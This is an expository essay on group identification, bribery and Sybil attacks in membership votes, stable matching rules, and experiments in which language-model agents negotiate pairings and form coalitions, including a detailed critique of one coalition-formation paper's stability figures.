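*How hard is it to control a group?* (Yang and Dimitrov, 2018) considers an outsider who tries to get certain agents admitted by adding or removing voters. The outsider might instead bribe agents to change their opinions. *Fine-Grained View on Bribery for Group Identification* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between paying for an agent, which then votes as instructed on everyone, and paying for each changed opinion separately.

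The table shows how hard each attack is to plan, based on results that Junker (2022) collects in *Manipulative Attacks and Group Identification*. "Hard" means the problem is NP-complete, and "easy" means a known algorithm solves it quickly.

| Attack | Liberal rule | Consent rule, *s* ≥ 2 and *t* = 1 | Consensus start | Liberal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding agents | impossible | hard | hard | hard |
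| Removing agents | impossible | impossible | easy | impossible |
| Bribing whole agents | easy | hard | easy | easy |
| Changing single opinions | easy | easy | hard | hard |

Under the liberal rule, the only way to get an agent admitted is to change its opinion of itself. Under the consensus-start rule, removing the only agent that objects to a candidate may be enough to admit it, and the new member may then bring in others.

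An outsider can also organise the vote in two rounds, first within each half of the pool and then among the agents that got through. By dividing the pool skilfully, the outsider can eliminate a candidate's opponents before the final round. The liberal rule is also immune to this form of control.

Boehmer and colleagues suggest using the cost of a bribe to measure how secure a decision is. With *s* = 2, one changed opinion would be enough to admit A. B and C are more secure. As long as either one still approves itself, two other agents would have to withdraw their approval of it to remove it.

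A result marked "hard" in the table gives less protection than it seems to, because NP-completeness concerns the worst cases as the numbers grow, and real attacks may be small. An outsider who can bribe two of 25 agents has only 325 sets of one or two agents to try. Under a consent rule, the outsider can also easily get a single agent admitted by finding out how many approvals that agent lacks and buying them. The difficulty comes from having to satisfy many targets at once on a limited budget. Even then, bribing *s* agents to approve everyone is enough to admit every target that approves itself.

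These results assume that the outsider knows everyone's opinions. An outsider without that knowledge has a harder job, but for reasons unrelated to NP-completeness.

### When copies can vote

Yang and Dimitrov's outsider has to choose from a list of extra agents whose opinions are already fixed, but somebody who can create agents can make them approve anyone. Under a consent rule, *s* − 1 new agents are enough to admit any number of targets that approve themselves. In the example with *s* = 2, A's principal needs only one copy of A, because A and the copy approve each other and both get in.

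Computer scientists call using fake identities to gain influence a Sybil attack. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that under majority voting an attacker can easily create enough fake identities to outnumber the honest voters. Yang and Dimitrov keep the thresholds fixed as the pool grows, and suggest percentages as a topic for later work. A percentage threshold raises the number of copies needed but doesn't stop the attack. If membership requires a majority, two copies give A three votes out of five, which is also enough to vote B and C out.

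The other rules have different weaknesses. Under the liberal rule, each copy can admit itself but can't change anyone else's status. With the consensus start, one new agent that disapproves of everyone leaves the group empty. If membership requires unanimous approval, copies add nothing to their owner's power, but only because every agent already has a veto. Copies can cause problems without being dishonest. A firm might start ten copies of its testing agent to get through a backlog, and under most of these rules they would have ten votes.

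According to *Safe Voting* (2020), attempts to design voting rules that clones can't influence have mainly produced impossibility results. One way around these results is to require more than a simple majority to change the status quo, as in the rules described in *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017). With a suitable threshold, fake voters can't force a change on the genuine ones, who can still make changes as long as no more than about a third of the votes are fake. Suppose 9 of 30 voters are fake. If 10 of the 21 genuine voters side with them, they have 19 votes, so a threshold of 20 stops them. The 21 genuine voters can still pass a change if they all agree.

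A membership vote works only if something limits the share of fake identities. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites Douceur's proof that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can prevent Sybil attacks under realistic assumptions. Distrusting all newcomers helps, but it also penalises the honest ones. The paper also cites a proof that no reputation measure that treats all identities symmetrically can resist Sybils, although some asymmetric measures can. So where fake identities are easy to create, a membership vote may have to give up the equal treatment that makes it look fair.

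A firm that runs all its own agents can issue their identities itself, or count one vote per principal. In an open system, even a fully decentralised vote on membership seems to need some authority to decide who counts as a voter.

### Several groups at once

Group identification determines one group at a time, so repeating it may not produce a partition. If the software firm held a separate vote for each of its three jobs, one agent might get onto two teams and another onto none.

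Kasher and Rubinstein also consider individuals who each propose a whole partition. Suppose A wants all three agents together, B wants {A, B} and {C}, and C wants {A} and {B, C}. Majorities put A with B and B with C but keep A and C apart, so majority voting on each pair doesn't produce a partition. The consensus axiom requires that two agents share a cluster if everyone puts them together, and the independence axiom requires that only opinions about that pair count. The only rules that satisfy both axioms and always produce a partition are oligarchies, in which two agents share a cluster exactly when every member of some fixed set of individuals puts them together. If that set includes everyone, a single objection separates any pair, and in this example all three agents end up alone.

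*Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (Fioravanti, Kurata and Stamatis, 2026) cites a proof by Cho and Ju that, with three or more named groups, such as the three jobs, axioms much like those above lead back to the liberal rule. Each agent would then choose its own team, which is the free entry that left A, B and C without a stable partition. If every job must also get at least one agent, both in the result and in each individual's proposal, only dictatorships satisfy consensus and independence.

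Fioravanti and colleagues avoid dictatorship by letting an agent belong to several groups. Under their axioms, each pairing of an agent with a job has a fixed set of individuals, any one of whom can put that agent on that job. If the rule must also treat all individuals alike, it has to accept every assignment that anyone proposes, so one agent could end up on every job.

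## Do matching rules pair agents better than free negotiation?

Sometimes a firm only needs pairs. Suppose a larger firm has three coding agents, 1, 2 and 3, and three testing agents, *a*, *b* and *c*, and wants to give each coder one tester. Each agent ranks the agents on the other side:

| Agent | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *b* | *a* | *c* |
| 2 | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| 3 | *a* | *b* | *c* |
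| *a* | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| *b* | 2 | 1 | 3 |

*c*'s own ranking makes no difference here, because every coder ranks *c* last. Theorists call this kind of pairing two-sided matching. A matching is stable if no agent would rather be alone and no coder and tester would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. This is core stability in a game where the only possible clusters are single agents and coder–tester pairs.

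### Deferred acceptance

Gale and Shapley (1962), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, introduced a rule that always finds a stable matching. One side proposes, and the other side holds on to its best offer so far:

1. Coder 1 proposes to *b*, while 2 and 3 both propose to *a*. Tester *a* prefers 3, so it holds 3 and rejects 2.
2. Coder 2 proposes to *b*, which prefers 2 to 1 and drops 1.
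3. Coder 1 proposes to *a*, which prefers 1 to 3 and drops 3.
4. Coder 3 proposes to *b*, which rejects it.
5. Coder 3 proposes to *c*. Now every coder has a tester, so the matches become final.

The result is 1–*a*, 2–*b*, 3–*c*. If a coder prefers another tester to its own, it has already proposed to that tester and been rejected for a coder the tester prefers. Testers switch only to coders they prefer, so that tester still prefers its current partner. The procedure is also fast. No coder proposes to the same tester twice, so five coders and five testers need at most 25 proposals.

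If coders 1 and 2 swapped testers, however, each would get its first choice, and 3 would still have *c*. But *a* would then have its last choice, 2, and would leave 2 for 3, which also prefers *a* to *c*. So the rule keeps the pairs stable by giving coders 1 and 2 testers they like less. When New York used the rule to assign students to schools, about 5% of students could have had a school they ranked higher.

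It also matters which side proposes. Suppose there are only two coders and two testers. Coder 1 prefers tester *a* and coder 2 prefers tester *b*, but *a* prefers coder 2 and *b* prefers coder 1. If the coders propose, both coders get their first choice and both testers get their last. If the testers propose, both testers get their first choice and both coders get their last. In general, every proposer gets the best partner it could have in any stable matching, and every receiver gets the worst.

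Honest reporting is the best strategy for proposers, but receivers can sometimes gain by lying. In the small example with coders proposing, *a* could claim that it would rather be alone than work with 1. Coder 1 would then propose to *b*, which would drop 2, and 2 would propose to *a*. Alvin Roth proved that no rule can be both stable and strategy-proof for both sides.

### Rules that give up stability

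Random serial dictatorship is the turn-taking rule from earlier, with the coders picking testers in an order set by lottery. A coder can't gain by lying, since it would only be choosing a tester it ranks lower. The rule ignores the testers' preferences, and none of the six possible orders produces the stable matching in the example.

Top trading cycles lets coders trade testers. Every coder points to its favourite tester, every tester points to its favourite coder, and the program looks for a loop. Here coder 1 points to tester *b*, *b* to 2, 2 to *a*, and *a* to 1. Each coder in the loop gets the tester it points to, and the remaining agents repeat the process. So 1 and 2 get the swap they wanted, and 3 gets *c*.

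The Boston rule, which the city once used for school admissions, works like deferred acceptance except that each acceptance is final. In the first round, *b* takes 1 and *a* takes 3. Coder 2 then finds its second choice, *b*, already taken and ends up with *c*. If 2 had dishonestly ranked *b* first, *b* would have chosen 2 over 1. *The Boston Public School Match*, by Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, describes the same risk for parents who rank a popular school first.

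In *School Choice*, Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez found serious shortcomings in the plans used in Boston and other American cities. In July 2005, the Boston School Committee voted to replace its rule. In a paper on that decision, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues discuss why the city chose deferred acceptance over top trading cycles, which is also strategy-proof.

Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) finds proposals that caused another coder to be rejected but didn't end in a match. In the example, *a* rejected 2 while holding 3, but later dropped 3 too. EADA removes *a* from 3's list and runs deferred acceptance again. This time 1 gets *b*, 2 gets *a*, and 3 still gets *c*.

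In the table below, "efficient" means Pareto optimal when only the coders' preferences count. The stability and efficiency entries assume that the coders report their preferences honestly.

| Rule | Result in the example | Stable? | Efficient for coders? | Strategy-proof for coders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 1–*a*, 2–*b*, 3–*c* | yes | no | yes |
| Random serial dictatorship | depends on the lottery | no | yes, once the order is drawn | yes |
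| Top trading cycles | 1–*b*, 2–*a*, 3–*c* | no | yes | yes |
| Boston | 1–*b*, 2–*c*, 3–*a* | no | yes | no |
| EADA | 1–*b*, 2–*a*, 3–*c* | in a weaker sense | yes | in a weaker sense |

Under the weaker form of strategy-proofness, a coder that doesn't know the others' preferences and learns only the result can never be certain that lying would have served it better.

### Language-model agents under rules and in negotiation

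*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* is the most direct comparison with free negotiation, and Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino preregistered its hypotheses and main analysis. Each market had five proposers and five receivers, and every agent knew everyone's rankings. The study combined five sets of rankings, three framings of the task (a job market, high-school admissions and nursery-school places) and two models (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), which gave 30 settings. It ran 100 trials of each way of matching in each setting.

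Under the matching rules, each proposer submitted one ranking and a program then determined the matches. In the negotiations, a proposer could send a receiver one message per round, either to talk or to apply, and the receiver replied. If the receiver accepted an application, the match was final. Negotiations ended when everybody had a partner or after 30 rounds. In one version, the system paired the negotiators at random each round, while in the other, each proposer chose whom to contact.

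Deferred acceptance gave a stable matching in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When agents negotiated with random partners, the rate never exceeded 60%. It was higher when proposers chose whom to contact, but still typically below 70%.

The results for efficiency were similar. Random serial dictatorship gave an efficient matching in at least 99% of trials in every setting, compared with at most 46% for negotiation with random partners. Negotiation with chosen partners was again mostly below 70%, although GPT-5.2 averaged 88% on one set of rankings.

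Deferred acceptance always finds a stable matching for the rankings it receives, so its failures must come from proposers that misreported. The table shows how often proposers reported honestly, with results from earlier experiments on people:

| Rule | Language-model agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | about 55% |
| EADA | 87% | about 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | 99–100% | 40–60% |
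| Top trading cycles | mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 56–96% |

The first two rows are the most comparable because they cover the same two sets of rankings for agents and people. People were more honest under EADA than under deferred acceptance, although only deferred acceptance makes honesty the best strategy. The language-model agents were more honest under deferred acceptance, as the theory would predict.

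Top trading cycles was the main exception. Honesty is the best strategy under this rule too, but many agents lied, and in the job market the rule gave efficient results in fewer than half the trials with some sets of rankings. With two of the five sets, deferred acceptance would also have been efficient if agents had reported honestly. With those two sets, it was generally more efficient than both top trading cycles and EADA because fewer agents misreported. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the agents may not have fully understood the more complicated rules. If so, a firm may do better with a simple rule than with one that has better properties in theory.

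The agents' written reasoning sometimes named the rule or its best strategy, although the prompts mentioned neither. The agents may therefore have been recalling textbook advice instead of working out what to do. Hoshino and colleagues see this as a reason to publish clear explanations of a rule, so that future models learn them. Because the agents may have relied on recall, their high honesty rates may not carry over to a rule that a firm has invented itself.

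Averaged over all matching methods, efficient results were also about 7 percentage points less common when the wording described the proposers as job seekers rather than as students or parents, although the underlying problem was identical.

The prompt printed for deferred acceptance in the paper's appendix describes EADA instead, and the paper does not explain why. This is probably a printing mistake, since agents behaved differently under the two rules. But if the agents did receive that text, the 95% figure is weak evidence of how they respond to deferred acceptance.

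### When the first acceptance is final

In some settings, negotiation nearly always produced stable results. When proposers chose whom to contact, 99% and 100% of results were stable in two job-market settings with Gemini, and 100% were stable in a high-school setting with GPT-5.2. All three settings used one of two sets of rankings.

In one of these sets, the five proposers all have different first choices. In the other, three proposers want the same receiver, but the two it rejects can go straight to their second choices, which are free. Under deferred acceptance, no receiver in either set drops a proposer it is holding, so making the first acceptance final does no harm, provided everyone approaches their favourites first. In each of the other three sets, at least one receiver has to drop a proposer for one it prefers, which the negotiation rules did not allow.

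That can't be the whole explanation, because negotiation usually did worse than deferred acceptance even when all five proposers had different first choices. In that set of rankings, all the receivers agree on the best and worst proposers. A receiver approached by the worst proposer may have held out for a better one, even though no better one was going to approach.

People do much better when matches stay tentative. In *An Experimental Study of Decentralized Matching* (Echenique, Robinson-Cortés and Yariv, 2024), participants did the same kind of task, with eight people on each side and full information about everyone's payoffs. They could make and accept new offers while matched, and a market closed after 30 seconds without an offer. Of the 85 markets, 88% ended in a stable matching, after an average of 46 offers and less than two minutes. Larger markets with 15 people on each side gave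 similar results.

Tentative matches could in theory cycle forever. In the example with two coders and two testers, suppose only 1 and *a* are matched. Tester *a* leaves for 2, then 2 leaves for *b*, *b* leaves for 1, and 1 goes back to *a*. Each move makes both agents in the new pair better off, but the market ends up where it started. Echenique and colleagues found that participants avoided such cycles, partly by turning down some offers that would have immediately improved their match.

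When their markets had several stable matchings, participants usually reached the median one, a compromise in which each person gets the middle choice among their possible stable partners. Deferred acceptance instead picks the stable matching that is best for the proposers. The side that would lose more by giving up its favourite matching was also more likely to get that matching. A rule that uses only rankings can't take into account how much each side would lose.

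*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* shows that matching rules beat a fairly rigid form of negotiation, in which acceptances were binding and each round allowed one exchange. It does not show how language-model agents would do if they could change partners, as the human participants could. The human participants also had other advantages, including practice rounds and a continuous view of all current matches.

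### What the comparison leaves out

Under the matching rules, the receivers made no decisions because the program used their true rankings. In the negotiations, the receivers were language-model agents that could make mistakes, so part of the matching rules' improvement may come from having half as many decision-makers. The experiment also tested honesty only on the proposing side, although under deferred acceptance the receivers are the ones with a reason to lie. If the testers belonged to an outside company, a firm would need to know how they report their rankings.

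The agents also received their preferences in the prompt. A real agent might have to work out which partner is best for its principal, and it would rarely know everyone else's rankings. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) comes closer to that situation by simulating a Chinese marriage market in which language-model agents meet only some of the possible partners, judge them without a ready-made ranking, and learn from experience who is likely to accept them. The resulting matches had a combination of welfare and stability that compared favourably with classical matching and simpler decentralised methods. The paper also cites earlier work by Axtell and Kimbrough, in which decentralised search gave higher average welfare than deferred acceptance but did not guarantee stability.

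Both models in the experiment are now well behind the best available, and GPT-5.2 ran with its built-in reasoning switched off. Newer models might negotiate better, or find lies that these agents missed.

Another shortcut would be to have a language model work out the matching. *Matching Markets Meet LLMs* (2025) tested seven models and found that they often misjudged whether a matching was stable. The basic models wrongly reported that some pairs wanted to leave. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* used rankings with ties and a stricter form of stability. The model it examined solved 56 of 60 small problems but only 19 of 60 larger ones. The model repaired one unstable pair at a time, and each repair tended to create another. A short program can run deferred acceptance without errors, so a firm has little reason to have a model work out the matching instead.

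### One pool instead of two sides

Coders and testers form two sides, but many pools of agents don't divide that way. If any agent can work with any other, pairing them is an instance of the stable roommates problem, and a stable pairing may not exist.

In the circular example from earlier, A likes B best, B likes C best and C likes A best. No pairing is stable, even if we add a fourth agent, D, whom the others all rank last. If A is paired with D, then A and C will leave their partners for each other, because C prefers A to B and A prefers C to D. The same kind of switch happens if B or C is paired with D.

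In 1991 Tan proved that no stable pairing exists if and only if the preferences contain a certain kind of circle with an odd number of agents. Such a circle has at least three agents, each of which prefers the next agent to the previous one. An even circle does not prevent a stable pairing because it can be split into pairs. In two-sided matching, every circle alternates between coders and testers, so it is always even.

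Glitzner and Manlove (2025), in *Perspectives on Unsolvability in the Roommates Problem*, give exact figures, which Mertens had calculated, for the chance that a stable pairing exists when preferences are completely random:

| Number of agents | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 75.0% | 96.3% | 59.0% | 93.3% | 47.5% | 89.1% | 32.4% |

Stable pairings are much less likely with an odd number of agents because one agent is always left over. That agent would accept anybody, so it can break up any pair in which one member prefers it to their partner. Three agents can rank each other in eight ways. In two of these, their first choices form a circle and no pairing is stable, while the other six (75%) have a stable pairing.

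With an even number of agents, the chance that a stable matching exists falls slowly as the pool grows. In simulations, it fell from about 64% with 100 agents to about 33% with 2,000. *The random stable roommates problem typically has no solution* (Chin and Michelen, 2026) proves that the chance approaches zero, as Gusfield and Irving predicted in 1989, and that it is at most *n*^(−1/17) for large enough *n*. That bound is still about 44% at a million agents, so the simulations are a better guide for real systems.

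Real preferences follow patterns, some of which guarantee a stable pairing. Suppose agents prefer partners whose servers respond fastest, and the delay between two servers is the same in both directions. The centre can then match the pair with the shortest delay and repeat this with the remaining agents, as with the shared score described earlier.

When the preferences follow no such pattern, a firm can use an algorithm that Irving published in 1985. It starts with proposals much like those in deferred acceptance, then removes partners from the agents' lists until each agent has one name left or some agent has none. If an agent has none, no stable pairing exists. The algorithm's running time grows only with the square of the number of agents.

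If the answer is no, the firm can leave one agent out of each odd ring and pair the others. No two of the paired agents will then prefer each other to their assigned partners, but up to a third of the pool may have no partner. Glitzner and Manlove found that odd rings are usually few and short in random pools, so the number left out should normally be much smaller.

Another solution is to let the agents in an odd ring divide their time, so that A, B and C each spend half of it with each of the other two. Software agents could probably manage this more easily than roommates, but the result would no longer be a partition, because each agent would belong to two clusters.

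## Can language-model agents form stable clusters by themselves?

In the matching experiment, each agent read its rankings in the prompt and needed only one partner. When clusters can have any size, an agent has to judge for itself what each cluster is worth. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, by Dongxin Guo, Jikun Wu and Siu-Ming Yiu, tests whether language-model agents making these judgments reach a Nash stable partition, in which no agent would prefer to join another cluster or be alone. It reports that they do so in 73.2% of cases with a suitable prompt, but the paper's formula implies that most of those partitions were not stable.

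### Six agents and a five-step prompt

The experiment used six agents, two each running on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all in versions from 2024. Guo and colleagues gave each agent ratings between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic, based on its answers to test questions. If *c*(*S*) is the average of the best ratings for the three skills in a cluster *S* with *k* members, each member gets

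[*c*(*S*) − 0.15 × *k*¹·³] / *k*.

The second term is the coordination overhead, which is 0.15 for one agent, 0.37 for two and 0.63 for three. Dividing by *k* shares the remainder equally.

Equal sharing can make a stable partition impossible. In one of the paper's examples, a strong agent rates 1 at the only skill and a weak agent rates 0.4. They get 0.85 and 0.25 alone but 0.32 each together, so the weak agent gains by joining the strong one, which then gains by leaving.

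Guo and colleagues assume that an agent reliably picks the better of two clusters if their values differ by more than some margin ε, but may pick either one otherwise. They estimate ε at 0.15 for GPT-4, 0.14 for Claude 3 and 0.22 for Llama 3. They prove that a Nash stable partition exists, and that the agents can reach it, if ε is less than half the smallest difference between any two values and some other conditions hold. The argument resembles the one for symmetric values, with total value rising at every move. But by their figures ε would have to be below 0.04, so the guarantee covers none of the three models.

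In each round of the experiment, the agents considered whether to stay or move, and at most one of them moved. An episode ended when no agent chose to move. Episodes that took more than 30 rounds counted as unstable. The experiment had 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six ways of forming clusters.

The new method is a prompt called Coalition-of-Thought, which gives an agent its own ratings and the best ratings in its current cluster and in a possible new one. The agent then works through five steps:

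1. List what each member contributes.
2. Look for complementary strengths and for gaps.
3. Estimate how well each cluster would do the task.
4. Consider the overhead of coordinating.
5. State a preference for staying or moving, or indifference.

| How the clusters formed | Episodes judged stable | Consistency of preferences | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 28.3% | – | 58% |
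| Direct question to each agent | 41.8% | 64% | 72% |
| Each agent joins the cluster with the highest immediate share | 52.1% | 71% | 69% |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% | 75% |
| Several lines of reasoning and a majority vote | 62.7% | 79% | 77% |
| Five-step prompt | 73.2% | 86% | 81% |

Consistency is how often an agent gives the same answer when asked to compare the same two clusters again.

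### By the formula, everyone should work alone

The paper prints the agents' ratings, so we can calculate what each agent would get in any cluster. The last two columns below come from applying the formula to those ratings.

| Agent | Mathematics | Facts | Logic | Value alone | Best share in any pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (GPT-4) | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.573 | 0.190 |
| 2 (GPT-4) | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.563 | 0.182 |
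| 3 (Claude 3) | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.563 | 0.185 |
| 4 (Claude 3) | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| 5 (Llama 3) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.523 | 0.182 |
| 6 (Llama 3) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.513 | 0.177 |

Every agent does far better alone than in any pair, and larger clusters are worse still. An agent's share is at most 0.045 in a cluster of three and negative in a cluster of four or more. So the only Nash stable partition is the one in which every agent is alone. This partition also has the highest total value, so a controlling centre would choose it too.

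Even without the overhead, each agent would get more alone than in a pair. The best pair would be worth 0.75, or 0.375 for each member, while the weakest agent would be worth 0.663 alone. The six agents have such similar skills that a partner adds little, and the formula splits the pair's value between its members.

The error margins also cannot explain why agents formed clusters. Each agent loses at least 0.33 by joining a pair, which is more than the largest estimated margin of 0.22, so by the paper's definition no agent should mistake this loss for a gain.

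### What the stability rates measure

The experiment averaged 2.8 clusters per partition and 2.1 members per cluster. If all six agents had ended up alone in 73.2% of episodes, the average would have been at least 4.6 clusters per partition. The other rates don't fit the formula either. A random draw from the 203 partitions would leave everyone alone about 0.5% of the time, but random assignment scored 28.3%.

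This is because Guo and colleagues judged stability by asking the agents. At the end of an episode, they asked each agent whether it would rather leave its cluster to join another or to be alone. They asked about each option three times and took the majority answer. If no agent wanted to move, they counted the partition as stable.

The agents probably could not have answered as the formula would. The full prompt in the paper's appendix includes an instruction to assess the overhead but no formula for it, and no instruction to divide a cluster's value by the number of members. A shorter version in the main text does mention value per member. In one episode, agent 1, which had been on its own, joined agents 2 and 3 because its mathematics complemented their factual knowledge. By the formula, this move lowered its value from 0.573 to 0.038. The agent's reasoning was sensible if the goal was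 for the team to answer well, which may be how these models interpreted the task.

One set of results is hard to explain whether or not the agents knew the overhead formula. When Guo and colleagues raised the overhead's multiplier from 0.10 to 0.20, the average cluster shrank from 2.4 members to 1.8. The printed prompt doesn't contain the multiplier, so the agents shouldn't have been able to respond to the change. If they did have the formula, they should have stayed alone at either setting.

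The rates therefore measure how often agents settle on an arrangement that none of them asks to leave. This is still useful, because a firm doesn't want its testing agent to change teams every few minutes, whatever the agent's reasons. But if agents always answered "stay", every partition would count as stable, so a high rate doesn't show that the agents are in good clusters.

### Consistent answers or good ones?

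Guo and colleagues conclude that stability depends more on consistent answers than on optimal ones. An agent will stay in a mediocre cluster if it always prefers that cluster, but it may keep moving if its answers keep changing, even if it judges well on average. In one unstable episode, an agent that gave consistent answers only 62% of the time repeatedly joined and left the same cluster.

Across the five methods with measured preferences, stability rises almost exactly in line with consistency. But the quality of the answers, meaning how closely the agents' preferences match the formula's ranking, rises too. Consistency and quality have a correlation above 0.99, so a comparison of only five methods can't show which one explains the stability.

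Another experiment in the appendix suggests that stability depends on more than consistency. Guo and colleagues made the five-step prompt less consistent by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At a temperature of 0.7, consistency fell to 64%, the same as for the direct question at temperature 0. Yet 54.3% of episodes ended in a partition judged stable, compared with 41.8% for the direct question.

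Consistent answers don't guarantee stability in theory either. In the circular example, where A prefers B, B prefers C and C prefers A, all three agents could always answer consistently and still not settle into stable clusters.

The paper also gives a formula for the lowest stability rate to expect. It assumes that an episode depends on about 15 comparisons, 5 of them close. Agents answer consistently 86% of the time on close comparisons and 98% on the others, so the chance that all 15 answers are consistent is 0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.38. Guo and colleagues multiply this by the chance that consistent agents reach a stable partition, which they put at 0.90, and get a lower bound of 0.35.

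They estimated the 0.90 from the same kind of episodes that the bound is supposed to predict. Their theory guarantees a value of only about 0.38, which lowers the bound to about 15%. That bound also assumes that the values of any two clusters differ by at least 0.08. In the ratings table, however, agent 1 gets 0.182 when paired with agent 2 and 0.185 when paired with agent 3, a difference of 0.003. With that difference, the guaranteed bound falls below 1%. The observed rate of 73.2% is consistent with all of these bounds, but almost any rate would be consistent with the last one.

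The comparisons are more convincing than the theory. Agents given the five-step prompt settled more often than those using ordinary reasoning, and took an average of 11.4 rounds instead of 14.2. The clusters they formed also answered 81% of the questions correctly, compared with 75% for ordinary reasoning and 72% for the direct question. These scores don't depend on the value formula. Mixed teams were more accurate than single-model teams, which scored between 68% and 76%. However, all-GPT-4 and all-Claude 3 teams settled more often than mixed teams.

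The settling rate fell as the number of agents grew, from 82.3% with four to 57.2% with ten. The ten agents needed 28.3 rounds on average, close to the limit of 30.

### A second theorem from the same research

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis that Yiu supervised, gives a different bound for agents that use Coalition-of-Thought. With *n* agents,

probability of a Nash stable partition ≥ 1 − *n*ε − η.

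Here ε is the probability that an agent fails to choose its best option among those it can evaluate by looking a step or two ahead. (In the earlier paper, ε was a difference in value.) The chance that at least one of *n* agents makes such a mistake is at most *n*ε. The last term, η, is the chance that looking so few steps ahead isn't enough.

The bound quickly becomes useless as agents are added. The thesis puts ε at 0.157 for GPT-4, based on games from a separate test suite. With that value, the guaranteed probability is at most 0.06 for six agents and below zero for seven or more. For Claude 3 Opus, with an ε of 0.127, it falls below zero at eight agents.

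The term η also has to cover games that have no stable partition. With the original values for A, B and C, some agent has a reason to move in every partition, so even agents that never make mistakes cannot reach a Nash stable one. The theorem can hold in that case only if η is 1, and Guo gives no estimate of η alongside the theorem.

The thesis supports the theorem with the same three rates as the paper (73.2%, 58.4% and 41.8%), but attributes them to games with 4, 8 and 16 agents, whereas the paper attributes them to games with six agents. Two different sets of games are very unlikely to produce three identical percentages, so at least one description is probably wrong. In any case, the two works should count as one experiment.

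### What newer models have done

Guo and colleagues leave tests on models from 2025 onwards to future work. No published study seems to have tested whether 2026 models reach stable partitions, but several have tested parts of the problem.

Part of the question is whether agents leave a group when they could do better elsewhere. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put agents into arbitrary groups and had them share points for ten rounds. Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, and repeated the main tests on three Claude models. In one experiment, agents could move to a richer group at no cost. They didn't leave on their own, although many agents running on weaker models accepted when the richer group invited them. If wealth is the measure, these groups were not Nash stable. As in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, agents may stay even when they could gain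 by leaving.

Another part of the question is how much freedom agents can handle. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared four main ways of organising agents that all work on one task. The agents did not divide into clusters, but they could choose roles and, in some versions, whether to take part. In the centralised version, however, one agent assigned roles to the rest. In the most successful version, the agents took turns in a fixed order. Each one saw the finished work of those before it, then chose a role or sat out.

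With 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, taking turns scored 0.875 for quality, compared with 0.767 for central control. Gains were similar with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, at about 12%. In a smaller test with GPT-4.1-mini, taking turns scored 0.724. When all the agents instead chose at once, knowing only what roles they had played in earlier tasks, the score was 0.503, apparently because agents that couldn't see one another's choices duplicated roles.

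Dochkina attributes this to letting agents choose their own roles. But under central control, the agents worked in parallel and couldn't build on one another's results, so part of the gain may come from better information. Free choice of roles also didn't help every model. In another test with eight agents, it improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.5% compared with fixed roles but lowered GLM-5's by 9.6%.

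Agents can also form alliances that nobody designed. *Agent Island* (2026) prints the reasoning of one player in a game where language models vote to eliminate one another. The player has a firm pact with one rival and a vaguer understanding with a second. Its ally has pointed out that the second rival and another player used nearly identical wording. The player infers that those two are coordinating and concludes that they form a bloc with a third player. That bloc voted against the ally in the previous round, so the player has an understanding with a member of the opposing bloc. Alliances like these overlap, so they don't partition the players.

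The five-step prompt omitted payoffs, which leaves open what agents do when they know exactly what they stand to gain or lose. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had Qwen3-Next-80B play three representatives, each trying to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative asked for a particular plan, another chose which plan to propose, and all three voted. If any of them voted against the plan, every group got a fallback payoff instead.

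The representatives approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone. On each of the other 83, the representative whose group would have lost points voted no. The voting rule resembles the veto that members have over newcomers under individual stability, and the agents used it as the theory assumes.

They were much worse at making proposals. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so choosing at random would have picked one of them about half the time. Without extra help, the proposer picked one in only 6 of 60 games, even though another representative had asked for such a plan and the proposer knew that it needed three votes. When Ali also displayed how many groups would gain under each plan, the number rose to 31. This evidence covers only one model and a fixed group of three, but it suggests that agents can recognise a good arrangement more easily than they can find one.

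### When a language model drafts the compromise

A separate mediator could make the proposals instead. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) studies a community that wants to agree on a text, such as a constitution. Each agent has an ideal text, and the existing text, the status quo, stays in force unless a majority unites behind another. Clusters form around texts, so an agent cares about its cluster's text and not about who else is in the cluster.

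Every agent starts alone. In each round, the mediator picks two clusters and proposes a compromise text, giving more weight to the larger cluster. The members vote, and those who approve move to a new cluster around the compromise. Under a stricter rule called coalition discipline, nobody may leave a cluster unless enough of its members approve. In the simplest version, an agent approves any text that is closer to its ideal than the status quo is. The process ends when one cluster contains a majority.

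In a small example with three agents, A, B and C, the ideal texts of B and C are 2 units apart, while the status quo is 6 units from B's and 8 from C's. The mediator proposes a text halfway between their ideal texts. B and C both approve it, and because two out of three is a majority, the process ends with A on its own.

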